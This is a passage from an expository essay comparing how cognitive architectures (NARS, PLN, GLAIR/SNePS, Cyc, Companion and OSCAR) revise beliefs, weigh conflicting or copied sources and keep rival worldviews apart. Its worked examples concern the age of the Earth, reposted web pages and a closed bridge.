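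Inconsistency does less harm in NARS than in classical logic, because NARS combines two premises only if they share a term. This blocks the principle of explosion, so the agent cannot use the disagreement about the Earth to draw conclusions about the bridge.

The course notes include a run in which three inputs can't all be true. The notes use letters, but one could read the inputs as "whales are fish" (f = 1.00, c = 0.60), "fish lay eggs" (f = 1.00, c = 0.30) and "whales lay eggs" (f = 0.00, c = 0.80). An AGM agent would have to give up at least one of these. NARS adjusted all three, to frequencies of 0.86, 0.47 and 0.05. It doesn't need a separate ranking of beliefs because it weights them by the amount of evidence. On this reading, however, the agent loses the most faith in "fish lay eggs", which is largely true, and keeps most of its faith in "whales are fish", which is false, because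 it had more evidence for the false belief.

Two conflicting beliefs affect each other only if the agent uses them together, which depends on attention. Tasks, concepts and the links between them have priorities that decay over time. The agent selects among them at random, favoring those with higher priority. When a container is full, the agent deletes the item with the lowest priority, even if that item would have been useful later. The table that holds versions of a belief has limited space too. So a NARS agent could hold contradictory beliefs for a long time without noticing, much as David Lewis did with his beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway.

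### Three copies of one page

Now suppose that three other websites repost the religious page word for word, and the agent reads them all. The copies add no new information about the Earth, but if the agent counts each one as new evidence, the totals rise to w+ = 13 and w = 30, which gives f = 13/30 ≈ 0.43 and c = 30/31 ≈ 0.97. The agent, which used to lean towards the truth, now leans away from it with more confidence than before. Two copies would have been enough to bring the frequency below one half, at 12/25 = 0.48.

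Wang's logic does forbid counting the same evidence twice, and NARS enforces this in three steps:

1. Each input sentence gets a serial number.
2. Each conclusion carries the numbers of the inputs behind it, in a list called a stamp.
3. Before combining two beliefs, the agent compares their stamps. If they have a number in common, it does not pool them. For two versions of the same statement, it picks the one with higher confidence.

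This stops the agent from confirming a belief with the belief's own consequences. Suppose the religious page is input 2. The agent might infer from it that all fossils are young, and then infer from this that the Earth is young. That conclusion also carries the number 2, so it can't strengthen the original claim.

NARS counts the reposts as separate evidence because they arrive as separate inputs, numbered 3, 4 and 5. In Wang's specification, each occurrence of a repeated sentence has its own evidential base. This is sensible for direct observations, because two sightings of black crows may produce identical sentences and still be two pieces of evidence. But a stamp shows only which inputs a belief came from, so it doesn't show that four of those inputs came from one author.

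A smaller gap is that stamps have a maximum length. When a belief rests on many inputs, the agent drops some of the numbers and may miss an overlap. Wang regards this as undesirable but inevitable with limited resources. A longer stamp would reduce this problem but would not help with reposts.

Wang wrote in 2001 that NARS had no information about the reliability of its sources. The 2020 design would record where inputs come from, so that the agent can judge the quality of each channel and adjust its trust. But a channel is a type of connection, such as a link to a database, so if the whole web came through one channel, the geologists and the reposters would share a rating. The only specific adjustment in the design is that the agent might give a channel's inputs less attention. It would then consult a claim from that channel less often, but would be just as confident in it. It would probably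 be better to give every copy the serial number of the original, so that the existing check on stamps would catch it. NARS would then need a program that recognizes copies, including reworded ones.

### From English text to NARS beliefs

Recent work has connected NARS to ordinary language, which an agent would need to read web pages. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) describes a benchmark for translating reasoning problems into Narsese, the formal language of NARS. The benchmark includes an example only if running the translation in a NARS program gives the known correct answer. This is a good check on the translation, but it does not show whether two translated pages are independent.

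In *PCRLLM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write two-step arguments in Wang's logic, with premises, rules, truth values and stamps, so that a program could grade every step. The results were poor. Even when the researchers recombined the best steps from three models, many settings produced valid answers less than 20% of the time under fairly loose grading. The models had at most 3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 examples each, so we can infer little from this about the leading models of late 2026.

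Li and colleagues' training data gave premises a default confidence of 0.9. If an agent reading web pages did the same, a crank's page and a major geological survey would each count as nine observations. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't attribute premises to particular parts of the text, and an agent that can't do this has little chance of recognizing a repost. They suggest that the logic could reconcile conflicting judgments from several language models, but models that learned from much the same web pages are not distinct sources. Pooling their judgments could repeat the error of counting copies as separate evidence on a larger scale.

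### Merged worldviews and old beliefs

Even if NARS detected every copy, pooling would still merge rival worldviews. The geologists would put the frequency of "the Earth is billions of years old" close to 1 and the religious community would put it close to 0, so the agent's 0.67 represents neither view. The original versions remain in the table for a while, but only as competing truth values for one statement. Nothing connects the religious page's answer about the Earth with the same community's beliefs about fossils, so the agent can't switch to that community's worldview and reason within it.

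Narsese allows a partial way around this because it can express statements about other statements. If the translation of the page attributes the claim to the community, the agent can store the fact that the community makes the claim as a separate belief with its own evidence. Reposts would then mostly strengthen that belief about the community, as they should, rather than belief in the claim itself.

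Accumulated evidence also makes early beliefs hard to change. Suppose an agent around 1900 had 100 items of evidence, all positive, that the Earth was less than 100 million years old, as Lord Kelvin thought. Ten contrary results from radioactive dating would reduce the frequency only to 100/110 ≈ 0.91. It would take 100 contrary results to reduce it to one half. By then the agent would have 200 items and a confidence of 0.995, so the next ten results would barely matter. *The self-organization of beliefs* acknowledges that opposite evidence can neutralize a belief but also adds to the total, which makes later revisions harder. The chapter also accepts that a stable set of beliefs brings bias when new kinds of problem appear.

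This is still better than the rule in Sukhobokov and colleagues' design, which lets the agent discard the new dates. NARS counts every result as evidence, and a single very strong result could have high confidence. The same inertia protects the agent from small numbers of reposts. If it had 1,000 items about the Earth's age, 900 of them positive, the religious page and its three copies would lower the frequency only from 0.900 to 0.896. Thousands of copies would lower it much further.

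### Beliefs as links between goals and actions

Wang has a general reply to complaints that such an agent may drift from the truth. *The self-organization of beliefs* states that beliefs serve to connect the agent's goals to its actions efficiently, on the basis of past experience, rather than to give a "true description" of the world. *Evidence and Uncertainty*, another of his teaching pages, calls a conclusion valid if the available evidence supports it. An agent with limited experience can't compare its beliefs with the world as it really is, so it can't reasonably be judged on whether they match it.

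The reply works fairly well for the bridge on Mill Lane. An agent that wrongly believes the bridge is closed may eventually go there, see traffic crossing it, and gain negative evidence. The reply works less well for the age of the Earth, because few actions would reveal the mistake. If the agent's goal is to answer users correctly, a false belief also leads directly to a bad action. The reply doesn't excuse the error with the copies either, because an agent that counts one page four times has misjudged its own experience, which is also a failure by Wang's standard.

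Even accurate beliefs can lead a NARS agent to choose a harmful action. Xu describes an agent that wants to avoid getting hurt. It believes that pressing a button usually leads to no hurt (f = 0.9), and that pressing it while a light is on often leads to hurt (f = 0.7). NARS programmers have commonly represented "avoid hurt" as a goal of bringing about "not hurt". The agent then treats pressing the button as a way to achieve this goal, and because 0.9 is greater than 0.7, it may press even when the light is on. Xu's solution is a separate "anti-goal" for things to avoid, which he checked on four small cases.

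### Probabilistic Logic Networks

Ben Goertzel, who also worked on CogPrime, developed Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) with colleagues to capture key features of NARS within probability theory. Like NARS, PLN attaches two numbers to a statement, but the first is an estimated probability that the statement is true. PLN also needs probabilities for individual terms, such as the chance that a randomly chosen object is a cat. In *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024), Goertzel found that the two systems often give similar results for the product of the two numbers when the term probabilities are very uncertain. When they are well known, PLN behaves much more like standard Bayesian statistics and the systems diverge.

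Goertzel found that deduction in NARS exactly matches deduction in one version of PLN, but he used an older NARS formula, so the two are less similar than his result suggests. For two premises, each with f = 0.8 and c = 0.9, the product of the conclusion's frequency and confidence is 0.52 under the old formula and 0.33 under the one in Wang's 2010 specification, which Xu still uses.

The more important difference for rival worldviews is that PLN generally requires an explicit context. Goertzel notes that "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life but less probable in cosmic physics. NARS can represent contexts as ordinary terms, but its rules work without them. PLN therefore gives designers more reason to state where a belief applies. But its contexts mainly specify what the probabilities refer to, which is not enough for reasoning within a worldview that the agent rejects.

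## GLAIR and Cyc: beliefs grouped by their assumptions

An agent can reason within a worldview it rejects if it tracks which assumptions each conclusion depends on. GLAIR, a cognitive architecture from the University at Buffalo, does this for every conclusion the agent draws. Cyc, a very large store of common-sense knowledge from the company Cycorp, divides its statements into separate theories that may contradict one another. Cyc is a knowledge base, not a complete agent, but the Companion architecture organizes an agent's knowledge in the same way.

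### GLAIR's layers

Shapiro and Bona (2010), in *The GLAIR Cognitive Architecture*, describe three layers:

- The Sensori-Actuator Layer controls the sensors and motors.
- The Perceptuo-Motor Layer connects the body to the agent's reasoning. It ties symbols to what the agent perceives, carries out routine actions, and keeps track of things like the current time and whom the agent is talking to.
- The Knowledge Layer holds all the agent's beliefs, and the agent reasons, plans and chooses its actions there.

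One GLAIR agent delivers packages in a simulated building. Each time it moves forward, the Perceptuo-Motor Layer adds a belief to the Knowledge Layer, for example that the agent is facing a blank wall. The Knowledge Layer also holds general rules, memories of past events and beliefs about the agent itself. *Metacognition in SNePS* (Shapiro, Rapaport and colleagues, 2006) describes the agent's symbol for itself as the same kind of symbol it uses for other agents, so beliefs about its own place in the world are ordinary beliefs.

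GLAIR passes the tests of storage, generality and consultation. An agent with the policy "when the walk light comes on, cross the street" will try to cross as soon as it believes that the light is on. But the Knowledge Layer holds everything the agent believes, from corridor walls to the origin of the universe, so GLAIR, like NARS, has no dedicated worldview module. Its advantage over NARS is how it records the basis of each belief.

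### Origin sets and contexts

The Knowledge Layer runs on SNePS, a reasoning system that uses a variant of relevance logic. SNePS distinguishes hypotheses, which the agent was told or perceived, from derived propositions, which the agent inferred. It stores each derived proposition with an origin set, the set of hypotheses used to derive it.

In GLAIR, a context is any set of hypotheses, and one context is current at any moment. The agent believes the hypotheses in the current context and every derived proposition whose origin set lies inside it. Some propositions have several origin sets because the agent derived them in several ways, and only one of those sets has to be inside the context.

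Suppose a GLAIR agent has read the two pages about the age of the Earth and stored four hypotheses, which it will help to name:

- Order: the Earth is at least as old as its rocks and fossils.
- Readings: laboratories have dated some of those rocks at billions of years.
- Methods: the laboratories' dating methods are reliable.
- Creation: God created the Earth about 6,000 years ago.

The geologists' context contains Order, Readings and Methods. The religious community's context contains Order, Readings and Creation, since its members need not trust those figures to accept that laboratories obtained them. As before, P is the statement that the Earth is more than a million years old.

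| Derived proposition | Origin set | Believed in the geologists' context? | Believed in the community's context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some rocks are billions of years old | Readings, Methods | yes | no |
| P | Order, Readings, Methods | yes | no |
| Not-P | Creation | no | yes |
| No fossil is more than about 6,000 years old | Order, Creation | no | yes |

The store contains both P and not-P, but the agent doesn't believe both in either context. If a user asks how the community dates fossils, the agent can switch to the community's context, find the answer and switch back. It can't later mistake the conclusion about fossils for a scientific fact, because the conclusion's origin set still includes Creation. The design by Sukhobokov and colleagues would need a similar label to keep its worldviews separate, and in SNePS the inference rules attach it automatically.

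Dropping an assumption is just as simple. Suppose the agent hears of a scandal at the laboratories and removes Methods from the geologists' context. It stops believing P, but P stays in the store with its origin set. If an inquiry clears the laboratories and the agent restores Methods, it believes P again without repeating the reasoning.

Programs that keep this kind of record are called truth maintenance systems. The first ones, starting with Jon Doyle's, stored each conclusion with the statements that directly produced it. To drop Methods, such a program has to follow the links from Methods to "some rocks are billions of years old" and from there to P, mark each as no longer believed, and then check whether either has other support. An origin set records the underlying hypotheses directly, so the program only has to compare two sets when it looks something up. *A Model for Belief Revision*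 (Martins and Shapiro, 1988) presented SNeBR, the belief revision part of SNePS, as the first working system of this kind.

Any set of hypotheses can serve as a context, so 20 hypotheses give more than a million possible contexts. Almost all would be useless, but users can name the few they want to come back to.

### Containing a contradiction

The proof of the principle of explosion went from P to "P or Q", where Q was any statement, such as "the bridge on Mill Lane is closed". SNeBR's logic doesn't allow this step. To conclude "P or Q", the agent must show that Q would follow from not-P and that P would follow from not-Q. It must also use not-P to derive Q. The closure of a bridge doesn't follow from anything about a young Earth, so the proof fails at its second line.

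When SNeBR finds both P and not-P, it combines their origin sets to get the hypotheses that can't all be true, which here are Order, Readings, Methods and Creation. It then records with each hypothesis that the other three, taken together, are incompatible with it. If the current context contains only some of the four, SNeBR does nothing else. The agent keeps using its two contexts, and can tell from the record that merging them would create an inconsistent one.

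If the current context contains all four, the agent believes a contradiction. It can still reason, and the logic lets it conclude from any three of them that the fourth is false. For example, it can derive from Order, Readings and Creation that the dating methods are unreliable. Because this conclusion depends on Creation, the agent will believe it in the community's context but not in the geologists'. Many people who believe in a young Earth do say this about radioactive dating. A GLAIR agent could therefore work out how people with a given worldview would answer an objection, even if the page it read never mentioned the objection.

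This protection has limits. Martins and Shapiro acknowledged that their logic had rules of proof but no formal account yet of when its sentences are true. Shapiro and colleagues add that an agent can typically reason from inconsistent beliefs only if the inconsistency is unrelated to the question at hand. The agent can therefore still reason about the bridge, but its conclusions about fossils may be unreliable.

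### Deciding which belief to drop

In 1988, SNeBR let the user choose how to respond to a contradiction. Martins and Shapiro demonstrated this with a puzzle about which of five women a man named Freeman will marry. The user guessed which women were teachers and which were over 30, and the program deduced that Freeman would marry Ada. It then found that the guesses implied three women were over 30, although the puzzle allows only two. The user could continue anyway, restart in another context or give up.

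The context held six hypotheses, and the program identified the three behind the contradiction. The user kept the statement of the puzzle but replaced the guesses about two women's ages, and this time the answer was Deb. The program didn't have to work everything out again, because some earlier conclusions, such as that Bea was not a teacher, didn't depend on the old guesses.

So SNeBR could list the hypotheses that might be wrong, but it could not choose among them. According to Martins and Shapiro, no system of the time had addressed this problem, although some had proposed solutions. The list helps little in the age-of-the-Earth example, because it includes all four hypotheses.

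Later versions ranked sources by credibility. The University at Buffalo group's list of papers, *Belief Revision and Defeasible Reasoning*, gives disagreement among informants as one reason a knowledge base has to change. Shapiro and Johnson (2000), in *Automatic Belief Revision in SNePS*, announced a version that would automatically drop a hypothesis when the choice was "obvious". To get the most from it, users had to tell the system where its information came from and which sources were more credible. In a 2006 example, a drone reports that an object is a truck, while satellite images suggest a helicopter. If the drone ranks higher, the system drops the belief that the object is a helicopter.

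Experimental versions could also reverse such a decision. SNePS keeps dropped hypotheses in its store, so if the drone later turns out to be unreliable, the system can reconsider the satellite's report. This would help with scientific discoveries, since an agent that had rejected the first radiometric dates because it trusted Lord Kelvin could restore them once it trusted him less.

Fogel and Shapiro (2011), in *On the Use of Epistemic Ordering Functions as Decision Criteria*, turned this into a general procedure. The user supplies an ordering of beliefs from least to most entrenched. The program takes all the sets of hypotheses that it knows to be inconsistent, which are called no-goods, and looks for beliefs to remove. It must remove at least one from every no-good. Each belief that it removes must be among the least entrenched in some no-good, and it must not remove any belief unnecessarily.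 If the ordering has no ties, the program works like this:

1. Find the least entrenched belief in each no-good.
2. Compare these beliefs, and remove the most entrenched of them.
3. Cross off every no-good that contained it, and repeat with the rest.

Step 2 prevents the program from removing beliefs unnecessarily. Suppose A is less entrenched than B, and B is less entrenched than C. Suppose also that A conflicts with B, and B conflicts with C. The weakest beliefs in the two no-goods are A and B. If the program removed A first, it would still have to remove B to resolve the conflict with C, and it would have lost A unnecessarily. Removing B first resolves both conflicts.

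If the ordering has ties, a second version of the procedure asks the user as few questions as possible to break them. Both versions resolve only contradictions the system has already found, so the remaining beliefs may still be inconsistent.

Fogel and Shapiro's main demonstration is about Fran, an old female jock who is a graduate student. A nerd says that no jocks are smart, and a sexist says that no women are. A professor says that all graduate students are smart, and according to a holy book, all old people are. The user ranks the holy book first, then the professor, the nerd and the sexist. The program drops the nerd's and the sexist's claims and concludes that Fran is smart.

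The same ranking gives a different kind of result for the age of the Earth. Suppose Readings and Methods come from the professor and Creation from the holy book. Order has no source, and the demonstration gives unsourced statements the highest credibility. Readings and Methods then tie for last place, so the program keeps Creation and prompts the user to choose which of the two to drop. With the professor ranked above the holy book, it drops Creation without prompting the user. In both cases, the user has to decide whom to trust before the procedure can apply that decision.

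The demonstration also gives each source one rank for all subjects, although a geology professor deserves more trust about rocks than about Fran. The ordering can be any function the user writes, so a user could rank sources by subject, but this would be a lot of work for an agent that reads thousands of websites.

### What happens when somebody tells the agent something

In the example with two contexts, somebody had already put Creation in its own context. GLAIR doesn't do this by default. In its basic cycle, the agent takes in a sentence, analyzes it using its current beliefs and, if the sentence is a statement, adds the main proposition as a belief. An agent that reads the religious page while using the geologists' context therefore adds Creation to that context. It may later detect the contradiction and, with a good ranking of sources, would then remove Creation. But the false claim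 about the bridge on Mill Lane would probably stay.

GLAIR also has an act called "believe", which gives new statements priority over existing beliefs. Suppose the agent believes that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and also believes that this statement and the statement that the Earth is about 6,000 years old are not both true. If it performs "believe" on the second statement, it first stops believing the first. This has much the same effect as the success postulate in the AGM theory.

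The act makes sense when the world has changed. In another of Fogel and Shapiro's demonstrations, an agent that believes it is facing west is told to believe it is facing east. It drops the old belief and keeps the rule that it can face only one way at a time, which is right if it has turned. The two pages, however, describe an Earth that has not changed.

Shapiro and Bona mention the alternative of storing each input as "X said S" and letting the agent reason about what to do with it, but they don't develop the idea. The religious page would then become the hypothesis "this page said that the Earth is about 6,000 years old", which SNePS can represent easily because it allows one proposition to be part of another. The agent could keep this hypothesis in the geologists' context because it doesn't conflict with P.

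To learn anything about the Earth itself, the agent would then need rules about trust, such as "if a geological survey gives the age of a rock, the rock is that old". Each belief the agent accepted this way would have both the survey's statement and the trust rule in its origin set. If the survey lost credibility, the agent could drop that rule, which would remove the beliefs that depended on it and keep those with independent support.

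Storing the speaker would also make reposts less harmful than they are in NARS. Three copies of the religious page would add three hypotheses about what websites said. If the agent had no rule for trusting those websites, its beliefs about the Earth would stay the same. If it did trust them, the claim would gain three more origin sets. SNePS doesn't count origin sets as weight of evidence, so four copies would be no more convincing than one. The extra copies would make the claim harder to remove, though, because the agent has to remove at least one hypothesis from every origin set before it stops believing the claim.

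GLAIR agents have never had to handle anything like the open web. In 2000, Shapiro and Johnson put the limit for SNePS at about 1,000 terms, which a single long web page might reach.

### Cyc's microtheories

Cyc's developers adopted contexts because their knowledge base had become too big. Lenat (1998) recalls in *The Dimensions of Context-Space* that from 1984 to 1989 they tried to fit every fact and rule into one "flat" world. In 1989, when Cyc had more than 100,000 rules, they split the knowledge base into hundreds of contexts. One advantage was that Cyc could now hold apparently contradictory information in separate contexts.

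These contexts are called microtheories. *Microtheories*, a short web text, defines one as an internally consistent collection of facts about a particular domain. Its example is a system with both a naive and a more formal theory of physics, which may be incompatible but are each useful in their own setting. The naive theory might be enough to predict that a dropped cup will fall, while an engineer would need the formal one.

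Microtheories inherit from one another. Forbus (2019), in *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology*, a guide to the open version of Cyc, gives this line as an example:

`(genlMt FolkPsychologyMt HumanActivitiesMt)`

Everything true in HumanActivitiesMt, which contains over 2,000 facts about everyday human actions, is therefore also true in FolkPsychologyMt, and a question asked in FolkPsychologyMt can draw on both. BaseKB is at the top, and its facts hold in every ordinary context. A special microtheory, EverythingPSC, combines the contents of all the others. It is "strongly inconsistent" but sometimes useful for finding out which microtheories mention a subject.

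The two pages about the Earth would fit well into this scheme. One microtheory could hold the facts both sides accept, so the agent would need to store them only once. A geological microtheory and a religious one could each inherit those facts and add a different age for the Earth.

A microtheory can't override or cancel anything it inherits. Lenat mentions the novel *Dracula*, whose world is like nineteenth-century Europe except that it has real vampires. A microtheory for the novel should inherit nearly everything from one for nineteenth-century Europe. But if the microtheory for Europe includes the statement that there are no vampires, the one for the novel will contradict itself. Somebody then has to move that statement to a microtheory that the novel's doesn't inherit from. Each new worldview might likewise require someone to move a statement they had thought nobody would dispute.

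People write most of Cyc's knowledge base. At Cycorp, specialists called ontological engineers add and correct facts, and a central server collects their changes for a nightly build. A GLAIR context can be any set of hypotheses the agent has, whereas in Cyc somebody normally has to create a microtheory, decide what goes into it and connect it to the others.

Lenat admitted that the first version had worked badly. Engineers were supposed to write down the assumptions behind each context, but rarely did because they saw little short-term benefit. Moving statements between contexts took so much computation that Cyc allowed only trivial cases. Cyc could also miss obvious conclusions. Suppose one context contains "if the bridge is closed, the buses take the High Street" and another contains "the bridge is closed". A user who asks about the buses in a third context gets no answer unless that context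 can import both statements.

His solution was to describe each context by its position along 12 dimensions, including time, place, culture, topic and level of detail. The religious page's claim about the Earth could then belong to a region that covers a certain culture. New statements would be easier to file, but somebody would still have to decide where each one belonged along every dimension.

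### Microtheories in the Companion architecture

The Companion architecture, from Northwestern University, still relies on microtheories. *Towards knowledge autonomy in the Companion cognitive architecture* (Nakos and Forbus, 2025) reports that the architecture's knowledge base, NextKB, holds over 700,000 facts in 1,300 microtheories. Every query and piece of reasoning takes place in a microtheory, which determines the facts the agent can use. The contents come from OpenCyc, additions that Companion users wrote, and existing resources that they converted semi-automatically. All of it has needed some manual checking.

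In practice, Companion agents use microtheories mainly to separate topics and tasks. One agent, SocialBot, answers questions about courses, staff and events in Northwestern's computer science department. It reasons in a microtheory that inherits from separate, compatible microtheories for events, people and courses. Nakos and Forbus mention that an agent could store two incompatible models of physics and query each one separately. They give no example of an agent that uses microtheories for rival religions or political outlooks, although nothing in the design prevents it.

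Companion agents have also begun to learn from text. One system read 2,679 articles from Simple English Wikipedia and extracted 976 common-sense facts, such as that male deer have antlers. Only 71.4% of them were correct, so a separate microtheory would be a good place to hold such facts until somebody had checked them. But Nakos and Forbus say that they have no settled rules yet for where learned facts should go or how they should interact with existing ones, and that few facts from learning experiments have been kept permanently in NextKB.

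Companion agents only recently became able to track where the facts in their knowledge bases come from. An agent can now tag each fact with a record of the event that supplied it, such as a conversation or a visit to a web page, along with the source and the time. If a newer version of a page no longer contains a fact, the agent forgets the fact unless another source supports it. Records can form chains, as in "Joe said that Tom said X", and the agent should stop believing X if it finds either Joe or Tom untrustworthy.

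This partly provides the "X said S" that Shapiro and Bona suggested, but the agent still treats S as a fact in some microtheory as soon as it stores it. Deciding how much to trust each source is future work. Nakos and Forbus suggest that the agent could judge a fact's reliability partly by how many sources supply it. If the agent counted three reposts of the religious page as three more sources, it would make the same mistake as NARS.

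### Choosing the context for a question

Neither GLAIR nor Cyc selects the context that fits a question by itself. In SNeBR, the user names a context, or the program uses the current one. Lenat says one of the main failings of Cyc's first contexts was that it was difficult to tell from which point of view somebody was asking. In SocialBot and the information kiosk that preceded it, the domain chosen at the start of a session determines which plans the agent follows.

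Designers could write rules for this. Shapiro and colleagues sketch an agent that adds numbers by counting when it has to explain itself, by written arithmetic when it has to show its work, and with a calculator when it only needs the result. But their rules assume that the agent already has a statement of which situation it is in. A Companion agent can also have beliefs about microtheories, so it could in principle store rules for choosing among them. One such rule would make the geological microtheory the default for questions about the age of the Earth.

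Other questions don't have such an obvious default. Forbus points out that even the categories in OpenCyc can differ between microtheories. A "carbon chauvinist", for example, might deny that an intelligent robot is a person, while somebody more liberal would accept it. An engineer can write an internally consistent microtheory for each view. If a user then asks whether the robot is a person, the answer depends on which microtheory the agent consults, and the agent can't determine which to use by measuring the robot.

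## OSCAR: beliefs held until a counter-argument defeats them

GLAIR and Cyc can keep rival assumptions apart, but a user or an engineer has to choose which ones to accept. OSCAR, an architecture by the philosopher John Pollock (1940–2009), tries to make this choice itself by comparing arguments. An OSCAR agent records the argument for each of its conclusions, looks for conflicts among the arguments, and believes the conclusions whose arguments are undefeated.

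Pollock started from the fact that any agent knows very little. *OSCAR* gives the example of someone who wants to adopt a kitten. They know a little about a few kittens and nothing about the others, yet they can still choose one sensibly. Most planning programs work only if they have every relevant fact, an assumption Pollock calls "simply preposterous". An agent that knows so little has to accept conclusions that its evidence makes probable but doesn't guarantee, and withdraw them if it learns something that undermines them. Philosophers call this defeasible reasoning. Wang designed NARS around much the same problem, but NARS attaches a measure of evidence to each belief, while OSCAR keeps the reasoning behind it.

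### What to believe and what to do

The OSCAR Project's website distinguishes epistemic cognition, which is about what to believe, from practical cognition, which is about what to do. Practical cognition sets goals, chooses among plans and directs the agent's actions. When it needs information, it sends a question to epistemic cognition.

Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel across town. Its practical cognition sends a query for a route to its epistemic cognition, which searches for one. Pollock gave route-finding to epistemic cognition because "this route will get me there" is a belief like any other, and later information can defeat it. The robot may plan to cross the bridge on Mill Lane because it believes the bridge is open. If it then reads that the bridge is closed, its argument for the plan fails and it has to repair the plan.

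When the agent can't answer a question by reasoning alone, epistemic cognition creates a goal of finding out, and practical cognition plans how to do it, for example by looking in a reference book. This doesn't protect the robot from a false report about the bridge, because the report seems to answer the question and the robot may never go and look.

OSCAR passes the tests of storage, generality and consultation. An engineer can find each conclusion and its argument, conclusions can be as general as "all mammals are warm-blooded", and planning depends on them. Like NARS and GLAIR, OSCAR has no separate component for a worldview. Sukhobokov and colleagues did not credit it with reflection, which is fair because the agent's control over its own thinking is the only part of the architecture Pollock says he had not implemented.

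### Two ways to defeat an argument

If an object looks red, that is a reason to believe that it is red. Pollock distinguished two kinds of information that could defeat this reason:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite. For example, a reliable colleague tells you that the object isn't red.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion. For example, you learn that a red light is shining on the object.

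Under red light, a reasoner can't judge an object's color by looking, so it should have no opinion about the color until it learns more. The light isn't evidence that the object is some other color, because red things also look red under red light. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, credit Pollock with introducing this distinction in 1970 and consider it vital to later work on computer models of argument.

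OSCAR stores its arguments in an inference graph, which shows what the agent inferred from what, and which conclusions defeat which inferences. In simple cases, these rules determine what the agent believes:

1. Starting points, such as perceptions, stand.
2. Any other conclusion stands if at least one argument for it stands.
3. An argument falls if a standing argument supports a defeater for any of its steps. Otherwise it stands.

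The rules don't give a single answer when arguments attack each other. Suppose you are in a windowless room. Jones tells you it is raining, Smith tells you it isn't, and you trust them equally. The rules allow two ways of labeling the arguments, one in which Jones's stands and Smith's falls, and one in which the reverse is true. OSCAR considers every labeling the rules allow, and believes a conclusion only if some argument for it stands in all of them. Neither argument does here, so you should have no opinion about whether it is raining. Pollock calls this collective defeat.

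### The two pages as arguments

Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology* (2000), treat testimony as a reason to believe, but derive it from more basic kinds of reasoning. For the geology page, the argument has three steps:

1. The agent perceives that the page gives the Earth's age as about 4.5 billion years.
2. It has learned from experience that statements on such pages are usually true.
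3. It concludes that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

The religious page supports a parallel argument for 6,000 years. With short names for the conclusions, the inference graph looks like this:

```
Geology report   ---------->  Old Earth
                                  ^
                                  |  each rebuts the other
                                  v
Religious report ---------->  Young Earth
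```

If the agent considers the pages equally reliable, it is in the same position as the person who heard from Jones and Smith. The first two columns of labels below show the deadlock, and the last shows the labels after the agent learns that the religious page has a poor record on geology.

| Conclusion | Deadlock, first labeling | Deadlock, second labeling | With Poor record added |
|---|---|---|---|
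| Geology report | stands | stands | stands |
| Religious report | stands | stands | stands |
| Old Earth | stands | falls | stands |
| Young Earth | falls | stands | falls |
| Poor record | not yet known | not yet known | stands |

During the deadlock, the agent has no belief about which age is right. It still has beliefs about which age each page gives, so it can tell a user the age stated on the religious page.

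Both ages in the deadlock imply that the Earth is more than 1,000 years old, so this conclusion stands in both labelings. But it rests on a different argument in each, and OSCAR requires a single argument that stands in every labeling, so without other evidence the agent won't believe it. Pollock accepted such results because he thought that every belief should have at least one undefeated argument behind it.

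Now suppose the agent has checked many of the religious page's statements and found that nine in ten were true overall, but only half of those about geology were. OSCAR can use a general rule that different statistics for a more specific group undercut an inference from the broader group. In Pollock and Gillies's example, 95% of people with spotted fingers have a certain disease, but only 5% of those who also have no fever do. If Boris has spotted fingers but no fever, the 95% figure is no longer a reason to think he is ill.

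The page's record on geology, called Poor record in the table, likewise undercuts the step from Religious report to Young Earth. OSCAR recomputes:

1. Nothing attacks Poor record, so it stands.
2. The argument for Young Earth therefore falls.
3. Old Earth no longer has a standing attacker, so it stands.

The agent now answers "about 4.5 billion years". The order in which it read the pages doesn't affect the answer, though it would under the success postulate. The agent can also trust the religious page on other subjects, whereas Fogel and Shapiro's demonstration gave each source a single rank on all subjects.

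Undercutting can also remove an old belief quickly. An agent around 1900 might have learned that Lord Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age relied on a false assumption about the Earth's interior. If that calculation was its only reason for accepting his figure, it would drop the figure at once, without the inertia of NARS.

### Accusations, strengths and copies

Dishonest sources can exploit undercutting too. Suppose the religious page's author adds that the geology page is unreliable, and the agent doesn't yet know about the poor record. If the agent trusts both pages equally, the accusation undercuts the argument for Old Earth. Nothing attacks the accusation, so the agent concludes that the Earth is about 6,000 years old.

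If the geologists make the same accusation in return, there is another deadlock. The agent believes neither accusation, and it also stops accepting anything else it has only from those two pages. Each accusation is undefeated in one labeling, where it defeats the other page's claims, so neither page's claims are undefeated in every labeling. Pollock and Gillies call such accusations provisionally defeated, and consider this the right response to two witnesses who call each other liars.

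Differences in reliability can break a deadlock. OSCAR gives each inference a strength between 0 and 1, and an argument is only as strong as its weakest link. A defeater works if it is at least as strong as the inference it attacks, taking into account the support for that inference's premises. If the geology page's argument has a strength of 0.9 and everything from the religious page has 0.8, Old Earth keeps its 0.9. If both have 0.9, Old Earth drops to zero.

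This is a large change for a small difference in trust. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock says he had become convinced that his 1995 treatment of strengths was incorrect, and that he had not yet implemented its replacement. According to Prakken and Horty, Pollock later explored letting a weaker defeater reduce the support for a conclusion without eliminating it.

When several arguments support the same conclusion, the 1995 theory uses only the strongest. Three reposts of the religious page therefore make Young Earth no more credible, so OSCAR avoids the error that NARS makes when it pools copies. But three independent laboratories also count for no more than one. Reposts can still bring back the deadlock if the agent trusts the sites hosting them as much as the geology page, because Poor record undercuts only the argument from the original page. The agent would then need another undercutter,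 such as the discovery that the sites had all copied the same text.

### What the designers build in

Pollock built in ways of reasoning, which he called reason schemas, and left most beliefs for the agent to acquire. Prakken and Horty list five that he formalized:

- Perception: if something looks a certain way, that is a reason to believe it is that way.
- Memory: if the agent remembers something, that is a reason to believe it.
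- Induction: if most observed birds fly, that is a reason to believe that most birds fly.
- Statistical syllogism: if most birds fly and Tweety is a bird, that is a reason to believe that Tweety flies.
- Temporal persistence: if something was true a moment ago, that is a reason to believe it is still true. This reason gets weaker over time.

Pollock argued that an agent could not learn all of these from experience. To discover that objects tend to keep their properties, for example, it would have to recognize the same object on two occasions. It recognizes an object partly by its properties, so it must already assume that those properties are fairly stable.

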